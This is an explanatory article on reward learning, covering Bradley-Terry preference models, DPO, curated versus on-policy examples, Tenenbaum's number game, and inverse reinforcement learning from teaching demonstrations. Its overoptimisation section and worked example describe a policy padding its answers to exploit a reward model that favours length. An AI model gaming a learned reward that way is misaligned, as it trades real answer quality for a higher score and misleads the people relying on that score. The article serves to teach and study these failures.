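# How curated and on-policy examples shape what a reward model learns

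## What a reward model learns and where its examples come from

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an AI system. Developers build one when they cannot write down a formula for the behaviour they want, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a tactful letter. Most people can still look at two attempts and say which is better, so developers collect these judgements, fit a function that reproduces them, and use it to score the many further attempts that no person will read. When the judges are people and the scores drive reinforcement learning, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against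 the reward model's scores.

The examples in the middle step may be the trained system's own attempts, another system's attempts, or cases that a teacher wrote or picked because they are instructive. The choice affects where the scores can be trusted and which goal the function rewards.

### Policies, reward models and preference pairs

The *policy* is the system being trained, and it assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. For a language model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward model takes the same prompt and answer and returns a single number, the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters. Builders usually start from a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its last internal state into the score.

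The standard training example is a *preference pair*, two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Lambert points out that the answer marked as better may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and may reward confidence even when the answer is false.

To get from such marks to scores, most builders use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that a judge picks one answer over the other to the difference between their scores:

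$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%; a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training then searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

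$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum being averaged if the model ranks it correctly by 2 points, and about 2.13 if the model ranks it wrongly by 2 points.

The loss uses only the differences between scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, as a result, adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every probability unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and a raw score does not measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

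Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, by putting

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

in the place of $r_\theta(x,y)$ in the loss above, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model and $\beta$ the price of moving away from it. This log-ratio is an implicit reward because a policy that maximises a reward $r$ while paying that price ends up with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solving for $r$ gives the log-ratio back, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair.

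Experiments on which pairs suit DPO are therefore also experiments on reward learning. One complication, noted in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), is that the quality of the implicit reward depends on how well the language model that contains it can generate text.

### Who produced an example, and who picked it

Discussions of training data often set "curated" examples against "on-policy" ones, as if a developer had to choose. The two words answer different questions.

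The behaviour in an example can come from the current policy, an earlier version of it, another model, or a person. An example is *on-policy* if the current version of the policy produced it and *off-policy* otherwise, so every update to the policy turns the last batch of on-policy examples into off-policy ones. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data tend to use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. He says the field's working assumption is that such answers make the best training data. He cites research that supports this, but also calls the need for such answers "not well documented".

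Examples also differ in how they were chosen for labelling. Some are chosen by chance, as when a developer labels a random sample of answers. Others are chosen by a rule, such as selecting answers on which the current reward model is uncertain. An example is *curated* if it was chosen by a teacher, meaning that a person, or a model standing in for one, picked, wrote or edited it for what it teaches. Mixtures are common. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences supplied by AI models, a rule chose one answer in each pair, the highest-rated of several, and the other was drawn at random from the lower-rated ones.

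A pair of examples can be both on-policy and curated. Suppose a teacher reads twenty answers that the current policy gave to one prompt, and pairs a short, correct answer with a long, confident, mistaken one. The pair is on-policy because the policy wrote both answers, and curated because the teacher chose them deliberately. If the teacher had corrected a line in one of them, that answer would strictly be off-policy, though perhaps only by a few words.

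Some examples are hard to classify as curated or on-policy. Lambert describes how developers build pairs for instruction-following. They prompt a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, prompt it again without the letter condition, and mark the first poem as the better answer to the full request. If the model is the one being trained, it generated both poems, so the rejected poem is on-policy for the prompt without the condition. But it may not be on-policy for the full prompt, because the policy might hardly ever write that poem when the condition is present.

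Both choices limit what a reward model can learn. Zhao notes that rejected answers may come from the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator, or people. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, Zhao explains, the model may learn coarse matters such as format or when to refuse, but not subtle truthfulness. If the two answers are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for who chose a pair or why, although people who learn from examples often take that into account.

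### Two senses of scope

Generalisation in a learned reward can mean the size of its *reliable region*, the set of inputs on which the reward model ranks behaviour as its teachers would. It can also mean the *breadth of its criterion*, which is how wide a class of behaviour the learned rule treats as good. If a teacher offers 4, 8 and 16 as good examples, "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit, but "even numbers" is the broader rule because it also admits 10.

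A reward model can learn a criterion of the right breadth but apply it reliably only to a narrower range of answers. Suppose it has learned exactly the intended criterion, that an answer should be correct. If all its training pairs were about school arithmetic, it may catch a mistake in long division but miss a false step in a topology proof.

A reward model that favors length will match the preference labels as long as the better answers are also the longer ones. A developer who tests it on held-out pairs from the same source will see high accuracy and have no sign that the model is using the wrong criterion.

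The region where a reward model is reliable depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the training examples include the kinds of behaviour that the policy will later produce. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives a statistical version of this requirement for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The goal is to estimate the win rate, which is how often that answer beats an ordinary one. Logged comparisons are enough to identify the win rate if they identify people's preferences "on the relevant support", meaning over the answers that the win rate involves. This does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption, which could make up for missing comparisons only with a further assumption about how scores extend to new kinds of answers.

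Covering the policy's answers with training pairs is hard because those answers change during optimisation. Zhao defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on the distribution that generated its training pairs and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. Stronger optimisation tends to take the policy further from the labelled answers. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, partly to keep the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

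Training a policy against a learned reward can, past some point, lead to *overoptimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. In Zhao's example, raters often prefer detailed answers to terse ones because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may learn to use length to predict their choices, and the policy then learns to pad its answers.

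### Correctness or length: a worked example

The padding problem is small enough to work through by hand. Take a reward model that can use only two facts about an answer:

$$r = w_1 c + w_2 \ell$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words, and training sets the two weights. Let every preferred answer in the training data be correct, let every rejected answer be wrong, and let the preferred one always be 100 words longer. The score gap in each pair is then

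$$w_1 \cdot 1 + w_2 \cdot 1 = w_1 + w_2$$

and the loss depends on nothing else. The weights (2, 0) reward correctness alone. The weights (0, 2) reward length alone. Both give a gap of 2 on every pair and hence the same loss, and a million more pairs of the same make-up would not separate them. This is *underspecification*: several different reward functions fit the training examples equally well.

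(Strictly, unanimous labels do not settle even the sum, because the loss goes on falling as the gap grows. Zhao makes the same observation about DPO when labels are nearly separable. Some disagreement among raters cures this. If they choose the correct, longer answer in 88% of comparisons, the loss is lowest where $w_1 + w_2 = 2$.)

Suppose the policy now produces a new kind of answer, one that is wrong and 300 words longer than a correct one. The correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's is $w_1 - 3w_2$, which is 2 under the weights (2, 0) and −6 under (0, 2). The two reward models could not be distinguished using any training pair, but they rank these answers in opposite orders. A policy trained against the length-only weights will learn to write long answers whether or not they are correct.

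The raters' choices don't determine which weights training produces, so the details of the procedure do. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero raises them by equal steps, since each contributes equally to the gap, and arrives at (1, 1). The long wrong answer then wins by 2. If the programmer had measured length in tens of words, each step on the length weight would have been ten times as large, and length would have supplied about 99% of the gap in the training pairs. Zhao describes the general pattern, in which a learner may settle on a shortcut instead of a stable feature because the shortcut is easier to exploit. If the shortcut is equally predictive in all the training environments, one cannot tell from the data that it is unstable.

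This can be fixed by adding comparisons in which the correct answer is 100 words *shorter* than the wrong one. The gap in these pairs is $w_1 - w_2$, which gives a second equation, so there is only one solution. That solution depends on the raters' choices, as it should. The table keeps $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ from the original pairs and varies how often raters choose the correct answer in the new ones.

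| Raters choosing the correct, shorter answer | $w_1 - w_2$ | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Lead of a correct answer over a wrong one 300 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 73% | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | (1, 1) | −2 |
| 12% | −2 | (0, 2) | −6 |

The new pairs help the reward model learn its raters' preferences more accurately, but they don't change those preferences. If the raters care only about correctness, the model learns that. If they actually like length to some degree, as in the 73% row, the model learns that too, and it scores the 300 words of padding as enough to make up for a wrong answer.

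If the policy's correct answers are nearly always its long ones, a random sample of its answers might supply pairs in which length and correctness disagree, but only slowly. A rule could search for such pairs, or a teacher could write some, but the teacher would already have to suspect that length is a problem. A real reward model works from raw text, where correctness is not a separate input and length is one of a great many features. Pairs that separate correctness from length may therefore leave correctness just as entangled with other features, such as a confident tone.

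## The number game: the same examples chosen in different ways

Most people who see 4, 8 and 16 as examples of a rule would guess "powers of two", although "even numbers" also fits. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for every example to be a power of two. The guess depends on the numbers and on the learner's *sampling assumption*, which is a belief about how the examples were chosen.

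### Eight players and the size principle

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum told eight people about a computer program that accepts some whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. He showed them one or more accepted numbers, which he said were picked at random, and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers.

After seeing only 16, people rated most test numbers about equally, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every power of two close to 1 and nearly every other number close to 0, even though "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" also fit all four examples. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which no simple rule picks out, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, and the ratings dropped below 0.5 about 2 or 3 numbers beyond the smallest and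 largest examples.

Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies each candidate concept's prior (how plausible it was before seeing the examples) by its likelihood (how probable the examples would be if that concept were correct). The likelihood depends on how the examples arose.

Under *weak sampling*, numbers come from the whole range without regard to the concept, and someone then labels each one. Each number has a 1/100 chance of being drawn whatever the concept is, so a set of accepted numbers is equally probable under every concept that contains them all.

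Under *strong sampling*, the examples come from the concept itself. If the concept $h$ has $|h|$ members and each is equally likely to come up, one example has probability $1/|h|$, and $n$ independent examples $X$ have

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

provided that all of them belong to $h$; otherwise the probability is zero. A narrow concept spreads its probability over fewer numbers, so it makes each of them more likely. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for narrow concepts the *size principle*.

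Take the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and, counting from 2 up, 6 powers of two. Strong sampling gives

$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

in favour of powers of two. A single example would give a ratio of only 8.3, which is why the ratings sharpened as Tenenbaum added examples. (Counting 1 as a power of two makes seven of them and lowers the ratio for four examples to about 2,600.) Under weak sampling the ratio stays at 1 however many accepted numbers the learner sees. To rule out "even numbers", the learner would need a rejected one, such as 10.

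In *teaching*, someone who knows the concept picks examples that will help the learner find it. A random draw from the even numbers could produce 2, 8, 16 and 64, but a competent teacher of even numbers would avoid that set because it points to the wrong concept. So the set is still stronger evidence for powers of two when it comes from a teacher. How much stronger depends on the teacher, and the table assumes one who picks each set of four with probability proportional to how firmly it would convince a learner who assumes strong sampling. The last column assumes that the learner considers only these two concepts and initially found them equally plausible.

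| Learner's assumption | Likelihood ratio, powers of two to even numbers | Chance that 10 also belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Strong sampling | about 4,800 | about 1 in 4,800 |
| Teaching | about 23 million | about 1 in 23 million |

On its own, the size principle would favour some implausible concepts. "All powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, counting from 2 again, and the same formula favours it over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. People do not take such a concept seriously, and Tenenbaum's model leaves it out. The model's 5,083 candidates are familiar mathematical properties and runs of consecutive numbers. It averages over the candidates that remain plausible, so its predictions are vague after one example and sharp after four powers of two.

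These predictions matched the players' ratings closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The $R^2$ fell to 0.74 without the size principle, and to 0.47 when the model kept the size principle but always used only the single narrowest concept instead of averaging.

A larger dataset gives the size principle less support. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared versions of the model with people's answers to 255 sets of one to four numbers, measuring distance from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (the maximum). The distance was 0.36 for the standard model, or 0.30 after tuning, and 0.33 for a version without the size principle. Short sets may partly explain this, since the principle has little effect with only one or two examples.

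A learner can also favour narrow concepts without assuming anything about how the examples were sampled. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found that when people judge how alike two things are, they generally give more weight to features that few things share, though the strength of the effect varied considerably between datasets. They cite an earlier derivation that explains this pattern as a search for features whose members resemble one another, without assuming random sampling. So Tenenbaum's result is consistent with strong sampling but does not show that his players reasoned about how the examples were selected, especially since he told them all the same thing about where the examples came from. To show that they did, an experimenter would have to keep the examples the same and change how they are chosen.

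### Changing who picks the examples

In a 2007 study of word learning, Xu and Tenenbaum gave children and adults the same examples chosen in different ways. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* illustrates the design with three blue circles that have lines in them, all labelled "wugs". In one condition, a teacher who knows the word picks all three. In the other, the teacher picks one and the learner picks the other two. Either way, the learner ends up with the same three labelled objects, and the word could mean blue circles with lines or any circles with lines. Learners kept the word for the objects most similar to the examples when the teacher had chosen all three, but not when they had chosen two themselves.

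The size principle predicts this. Suppose the broad category has four times as many members as the narrow one. Three examples picked by the teacher then favour the narrow meaning by $4^3$, or 64 to 1. If the learner picked two of the three without knowing the word, only the teacher's pick is evidence about the category's size, and the ratio is 4 to 1.

Lewis and Frank repeated the comparison in five experiments, four online and one in person. Their combined results showed the same effect that Xu and Tenenbaum had reported, but smaller. Fernbach (2006) obtained a similarly mixed result in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, where people instead judged how far a property extends. Participants followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently.

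Infants also seem to draw inferences from how examples are selected. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested children of about 15 months. An experimenter took three blue balls from a box with a transparent front, squeezed each one so that it squeaked, and then handed the infant a yellow ball that made no sound. The box held 12 blue balls and 4 yellow ones for 15 infants, and 4 blue and 12 yellow for another 15. The experimenter did the same thing in both conditions, but 80% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball when the box was mostly blue, compared with 33% when it was mostly yellow.

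Three blue balls from a mostly blue box could easily be a random handful. From a mostly yellow box they look like a deliberate choice, and the experimenter may have chosen them because only the blue ones squeak. Gweon and colleagues put this into a likelihood ratio that compares "all the balls squeak" with "only the blue ones squeak":

$$L = \frac{\beta^n}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta^n}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of blue balls in the box, $n$ the number of blue balls drawn, and $\alpha$ the prior probability that the experimenter picks only balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, a selective experimenter and a random one each draw $n$ blue balls in a row with probability $\beta^n$. If only the blue balls squeak, a selective experimenter always draws blue, while the probability for a random one is still $\beta^n$. With $n = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $L$ is 0.59 for the mostly blue box and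 0.03 for the mostly yellow one. With $\alpha = 0$, which is weak sampling, $L$ is 1 for both boxes, as in the number game.

A simpler explanation would be that infants extend a property from the common colour to the rare one but not the other way round. Gweon and colleagues tested this with a second experiment, in which the experimenter drew either one or three blue balls from the mostly yellow box. The colour explanation predicts no difference between the two cases, whereas the formula gives an $L$ of 0.4 for one ball. They report that across five experiments, infants generalised as if the experimenter were picking selectively, unless her behaviour showed that she was drawing at random. The groups were small, and the percentages in the first experiment represent 12 of 15 infants and 5 of 15.

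### What a teacher leaves out

Psychologists do not always separate teaching, or helpful sampling, from strong sampling. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* notes that many studies instead contrast helpful sampling with random sampling, and that helpful and strong sampling lead to different inferences only in some settings. One is a demonstration, where a learner can draw conclusions from what a knowledgeable teacher did not show.

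In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed mirror image. In the teaching condition, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, then made it squeak. In another, she gave the same demonstration but broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in the last she demonstrated nothing. Each child then played with the toy alone.

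| | Taught | Interrupted | Accidental | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |

The comparison with the interrupted lesson is the most informative, because those children saw the same adult demonstrate the same squeak in the same words, but the interrupted teacher might have had more to show. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children sensibly inferred that the toy probably had no other functions, since a helpful teacher who knew the toy would have demonstrated them, although it actually had three more. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after one given to an adult, who might need to learn different things.

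Teaching can also fail when the learner does not recognise it. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people taught others the boundary of a rectangle by labelling points. Teachers placed their points near the corners. Learners did well when they knew that someone had picked these points to be helpful, and worse when the experimenters told them that the same points were random.

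### Language models in the number game

Two tests from 2025 examined whether language models narrow their guesses in the same way. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on the number game. The researchers used 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities, each of which fitted at least two concepts. For example, Frankfurt and Marseille fit both "European cities" and "cities in the northern hemisphere". The researchers measured how closely a model's yes-or-no answers matched the narrowest concept that fitted, and whether the match improved with more examples.

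The plainest prompt described a computer program, listed the numbers it had produced and asked whether it would also produce another number. The models mostly did no better than answering at random or always answering "yes". Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85% of the questions about numbers, while people did so 24% of the time. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

A second prompt included two worked answers that reasoned from a shared property, such as divisibility by 3. This helped GPT-4o but only occasionally helped the other models. When a third prompt listed the relevant properties of every example and of the number in question, GPT-4o narrowed its answers much as people do. Most of the other models narrowed theirs somewhat, though not always on both games, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when the researchers asked it directly about such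 properties of numbers, so lack of knowledge does not explain its poor results on the plain prompt.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models need explicit access to the candidate concepts to favour the narrow ones. But a model given a list of properties can also take a shortcut and accept only numbers that have every property the examples share. For 2, 8, 16 and 64, this selects the powers of two without any reasoning about how likely the examples were.

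Bazigaran and Sohn found a different failure in o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Given a single example, it mostly accepted only that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with it. Of the versions of Tenenbaum's model that they tried, the one without the size principle fitted o1-mini worst, at a distance of 0.65. The best fit, at 0.42, came from a version that drops the priors and picks the concept with the highest likelihood. Without priors, the size principle favors the narrowest concept, which after one example is the example alone. Given four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the standard model as people's were.

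The plain prompt's answers were too broad in one test, and o1-mini's were too narrow in the other. Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B and found that all three behaved less systematically. As of October 2026, these models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Identical pairs, identical reward models

In the word-learning experiment, children and adults who saw identical examples generalised differently depending on who had picked them. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss cannot do this, because the loss only scores how well the model predicts the label on each pair it receives. Suppose two developers have the same thousand preference pairs, but one got them from a teacher who chose each pair to make a point, and the other drew them at random from a policy's answers. If both train with this loss,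 their reward models will be the same apart from chance variation in training.

The reason is visible if one writes out the probability of a whole dataset under a candidate reward function $r$:

$$P(\text{pairs}, \text{labels} \mid r) = P(\text{pairs} \mid r)\;\times\;P(\text{labels} \mid \text{pairs}, r)$$

Bradley-Terry training uses only the second factor. The size principle comes from the first factor, because it concerns how likely these particular examples were to appear.

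When pairs are drawn at random from the policy's answers, omitting the first factor loses little or no information. The policy produces the same answers whichever reward function the raters have in mind, although a policy already trained on the same raters' preferences carries some trace of them. Omitting the factor is also harmless when pairs are selected by the current reward model's uncertainty, because that selection depends only on labels already collected. The factor matters when a teacher chooses the pairs, because someone who wants to convey "powers of two" picks different pairs from someone who wants to convey "even numbers", and the loss discards that evidence.

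In the number game, suppose a teacher marks 2 as better than 7, 8 as better than 15, 16 as better than 33, and 64 as better than 51. One reward function gives 2 points to every even number, another gives 2 points to every power of two, and both give 0 to all other numbers. Both put the preferred number 2 points ahead in every pair, so their losses are equal and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A person who took the four preferred numbers as random draws from the concept would have put the ratio at about 4,800 in favor of powers of two.

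A pair with 16 marked as better than 10 separates the two functions. The powers-of-two function gives that choice a probability of 88%, while the even-number function scores the two numbers equally and gives it 50%. The likelihood ratio in favour of powers of two is 1.76 for one such pair and about 10 for four. A larger score gap could raise the ratio for one pair, but never above 2. In Bradley-Terry training, then, rejected answers have to supply the evidence that a human learner would partly get from how the good examples were chosen. A teacher used to human learners might leave the rejected answers out as unnecessary.

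A learner can use the missing factor if its designers build it in. Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people, most with little programming experience, to teach text patterns such as "exactly five digits" by writing strings that did or did not match. The teachers often wrote a matching string and then edited it slightly into a near miss. Ouyang and Frank gave these examples to two Bayesian learners. One accounted only for whether a pattern predicted the labels on the given strings, which they note implicitly assumes weak sampling. The other also accounted for which examples a helpful teacher would have written for each pattern. The second learner generally did better, and at worst did about as well. In one setting, it gave the right pattern a probability of 0.80, while the first gave it 0.25.

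Each learner chose among only three patterns, and the calculation takes a lot of computation because the model of the teacher has to run a model of the learner many times. Ouyang and Frank show that teachers' examples contain the information and that a small program can extract it. We can only guess whether the same method would improve a reward model with billions of parameters. They also suggest that wrong labels could do more harm to a learner who expects helpful examples, and the teachers in their study mislabelled 6.6% of the strings.

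The loss does not imply that reward models generalise too broadly. When the pairs fit more than one criterion, the details of training determine which one the model learns, and they may favour a narrow one. But the model would learn the same criterion whether or not a teacher had intended it.

A language model that judges answers after reading examples in its prompt, by contrast, has all the examples available at once, and the prompt can state who picked them and why. It could in principle adjust its judgements as the children in the word-learning study did. Neither of the 2025 tests varied what the models were told about where the numbers came from, so they show how far some older models narrow their guesses but not whether a model would stop narrowing them under weak sampling. A direct test would present the same examples twice, described once as a teacher's choice and once as random draws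 that someone labelled afterwards, and compare the model's answers.

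## Grid worlds: demonstrations made to teach

Learners can also infer a reward from demonstrations, in which someone performs a task and nobody labels anything as better or worse. The learner estimates how probable the demonstration would be under each candidate reward. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, this requires an assumption about how the demonstrator chose what to do. Most algorithms assume that the demonstrator was simply doing the task well. Several experiments in small grid worlds, where people steer a marker across coloured squares, have examined what happens when the demonstrator is trying to teach.

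### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses this by inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Usually many rewards would explain the same behaviour. Someone who drives to work along the river may like the view, hate traffic lights or want to avoid a toll, and we can't tell which from one drive.

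IRL algorithms narrow down the possible reward functions by assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption rules out much of what good teachers do. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

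They recast the problem as a game between a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although neither is written into the rules. In the version closest to ordinary IRL, the human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

The example is about office supplies. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

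Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that she values the two items equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's output is then worth 4.1 more, for a loss of 0.02 on her own turn.

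The same sum gives the range of $\theta$ in which she should make one of each. Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while 51 of each item are worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. These totals are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, and by symmetry the total for paperclips equals 51 at $\theta = 51/92$, so the range is about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. The robot takes everyone in the range to be indifferent, which is slightly wrong for nearly all of them, but it makes the better choice for them.

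Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that the best demonstration for a learner isn't always the best performance of the task. The proof shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. To test for the effect in a less contrived setting, they ran simulations on a grid with areas of higher and lower reward. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little except where that spot was. An instructive demonstrator, also an algorithm, visited another valuable area as well. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, a robot using a standard IRL algorithm inferred the reward more accurately from the instructive demonstrations and then collected more reward.

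The instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection cannot tell apart the many rewards that share the same best path.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users of such systems would teach in this way. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) questions whether this is practical for complicated robot tasks, because teaching optimally requires a person to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. It may be easier just to perform the task well.

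### Doing, observing and showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether untrained people teach this way in *Showing versus Doing*. They began with a three-part model.

*Doing* means choosing actions for the reward they bring. In state $s$, a person with reward $R$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

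where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action; when it is very large, the choice is random. Multiplying these probabilities over every step gives the probability of a whole path $j$.

*Observing* means applying Bayes' rule to a path on the assumption that the person was doing the task:

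$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the products to make the probabilities of all the candidate rewards add up to 1.

*Showing* means choosing a path for the belief it will produce in such an observer:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

This time the probabilities of all the possible paths add up to 1. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how selective the teacher is, from picking paths at random when $\alpha$ is zero to always picking the most convincing one when $\alpha$ is very large.

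Ho and colleagues use a very small grid to prove that showing someone a goal can differ from simply pursuing it, even when every path reaches the goal. The grid has two rows of three squares, with the start in the middle of the bottom row, goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. Two equally short paths lead to X, one going left and then up, the other up and then left. A person who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either. But a first step up is also on a short path to Y, so an observer can't learn from it which goal the person is pursuing.

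A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a person heading for X first moves left 45% of the time, up 45% and right 10%, and then steps into X 90% of the time. A person heading for Y first moves right 45% of the time, up 45% and left 10%, and steps into X from a neighbouring square 10% of the time. The observer gives X a probability of 90% after "up, left" and about 98% after "left, up". A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ chooses the two paths almost equally often, while one with $\alpha = 20$ chooses "left, up" about five times as often.

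### Three goals and three colours

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online, one of whom they later excluded for missing data. Each person steered towards one of three marked goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner performed after seeing their path without knowing the goal.

For two of the goals, the model favoured one way in over another because it was harder to mistake for a path to a different goal. People who were showing took this distinctive way in on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were doing. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved more often on their way to it (0.83 trials against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have swerved to make it clearer that they intended to head directly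 for the goal. None of this signalling was strictly necessary, because arriving at a goal already identifies it.

The second experiment gave the demonstrators more to teach. Another 60 people crossed a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points, and Ho and colleagues excluded two of them. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe or take away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone practised with all eight, then demonstrated each one knowing which colours were safe. The showing group knew that a partner would watch their path and apply what they learned from it to a different grid.

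A short route is a poor lesson here because, if it never touches purple, an observer cannot tell whether purple is dangerous or just out of the way. People who were doing the task took short routes. Those who were showing it detoured through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when harmless white ones were available, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were doing the task. Total points did not differ detectably between showing and doing, partly because there was no penalty for extra steps.

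Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that adjusts a weight for each colour until the observed path is as probable as possible for someone doing the task. The algorithm recovered weights closer to the true ones when it learned from showing, whether the paths came from people or from the model. It does not account for teaching, and it searches a continuous range of weights, whereas the model's teacher considers only eight candidate rewards. The showing paths still helped because they visited the tiles that a learner would otherwise have to guess about.

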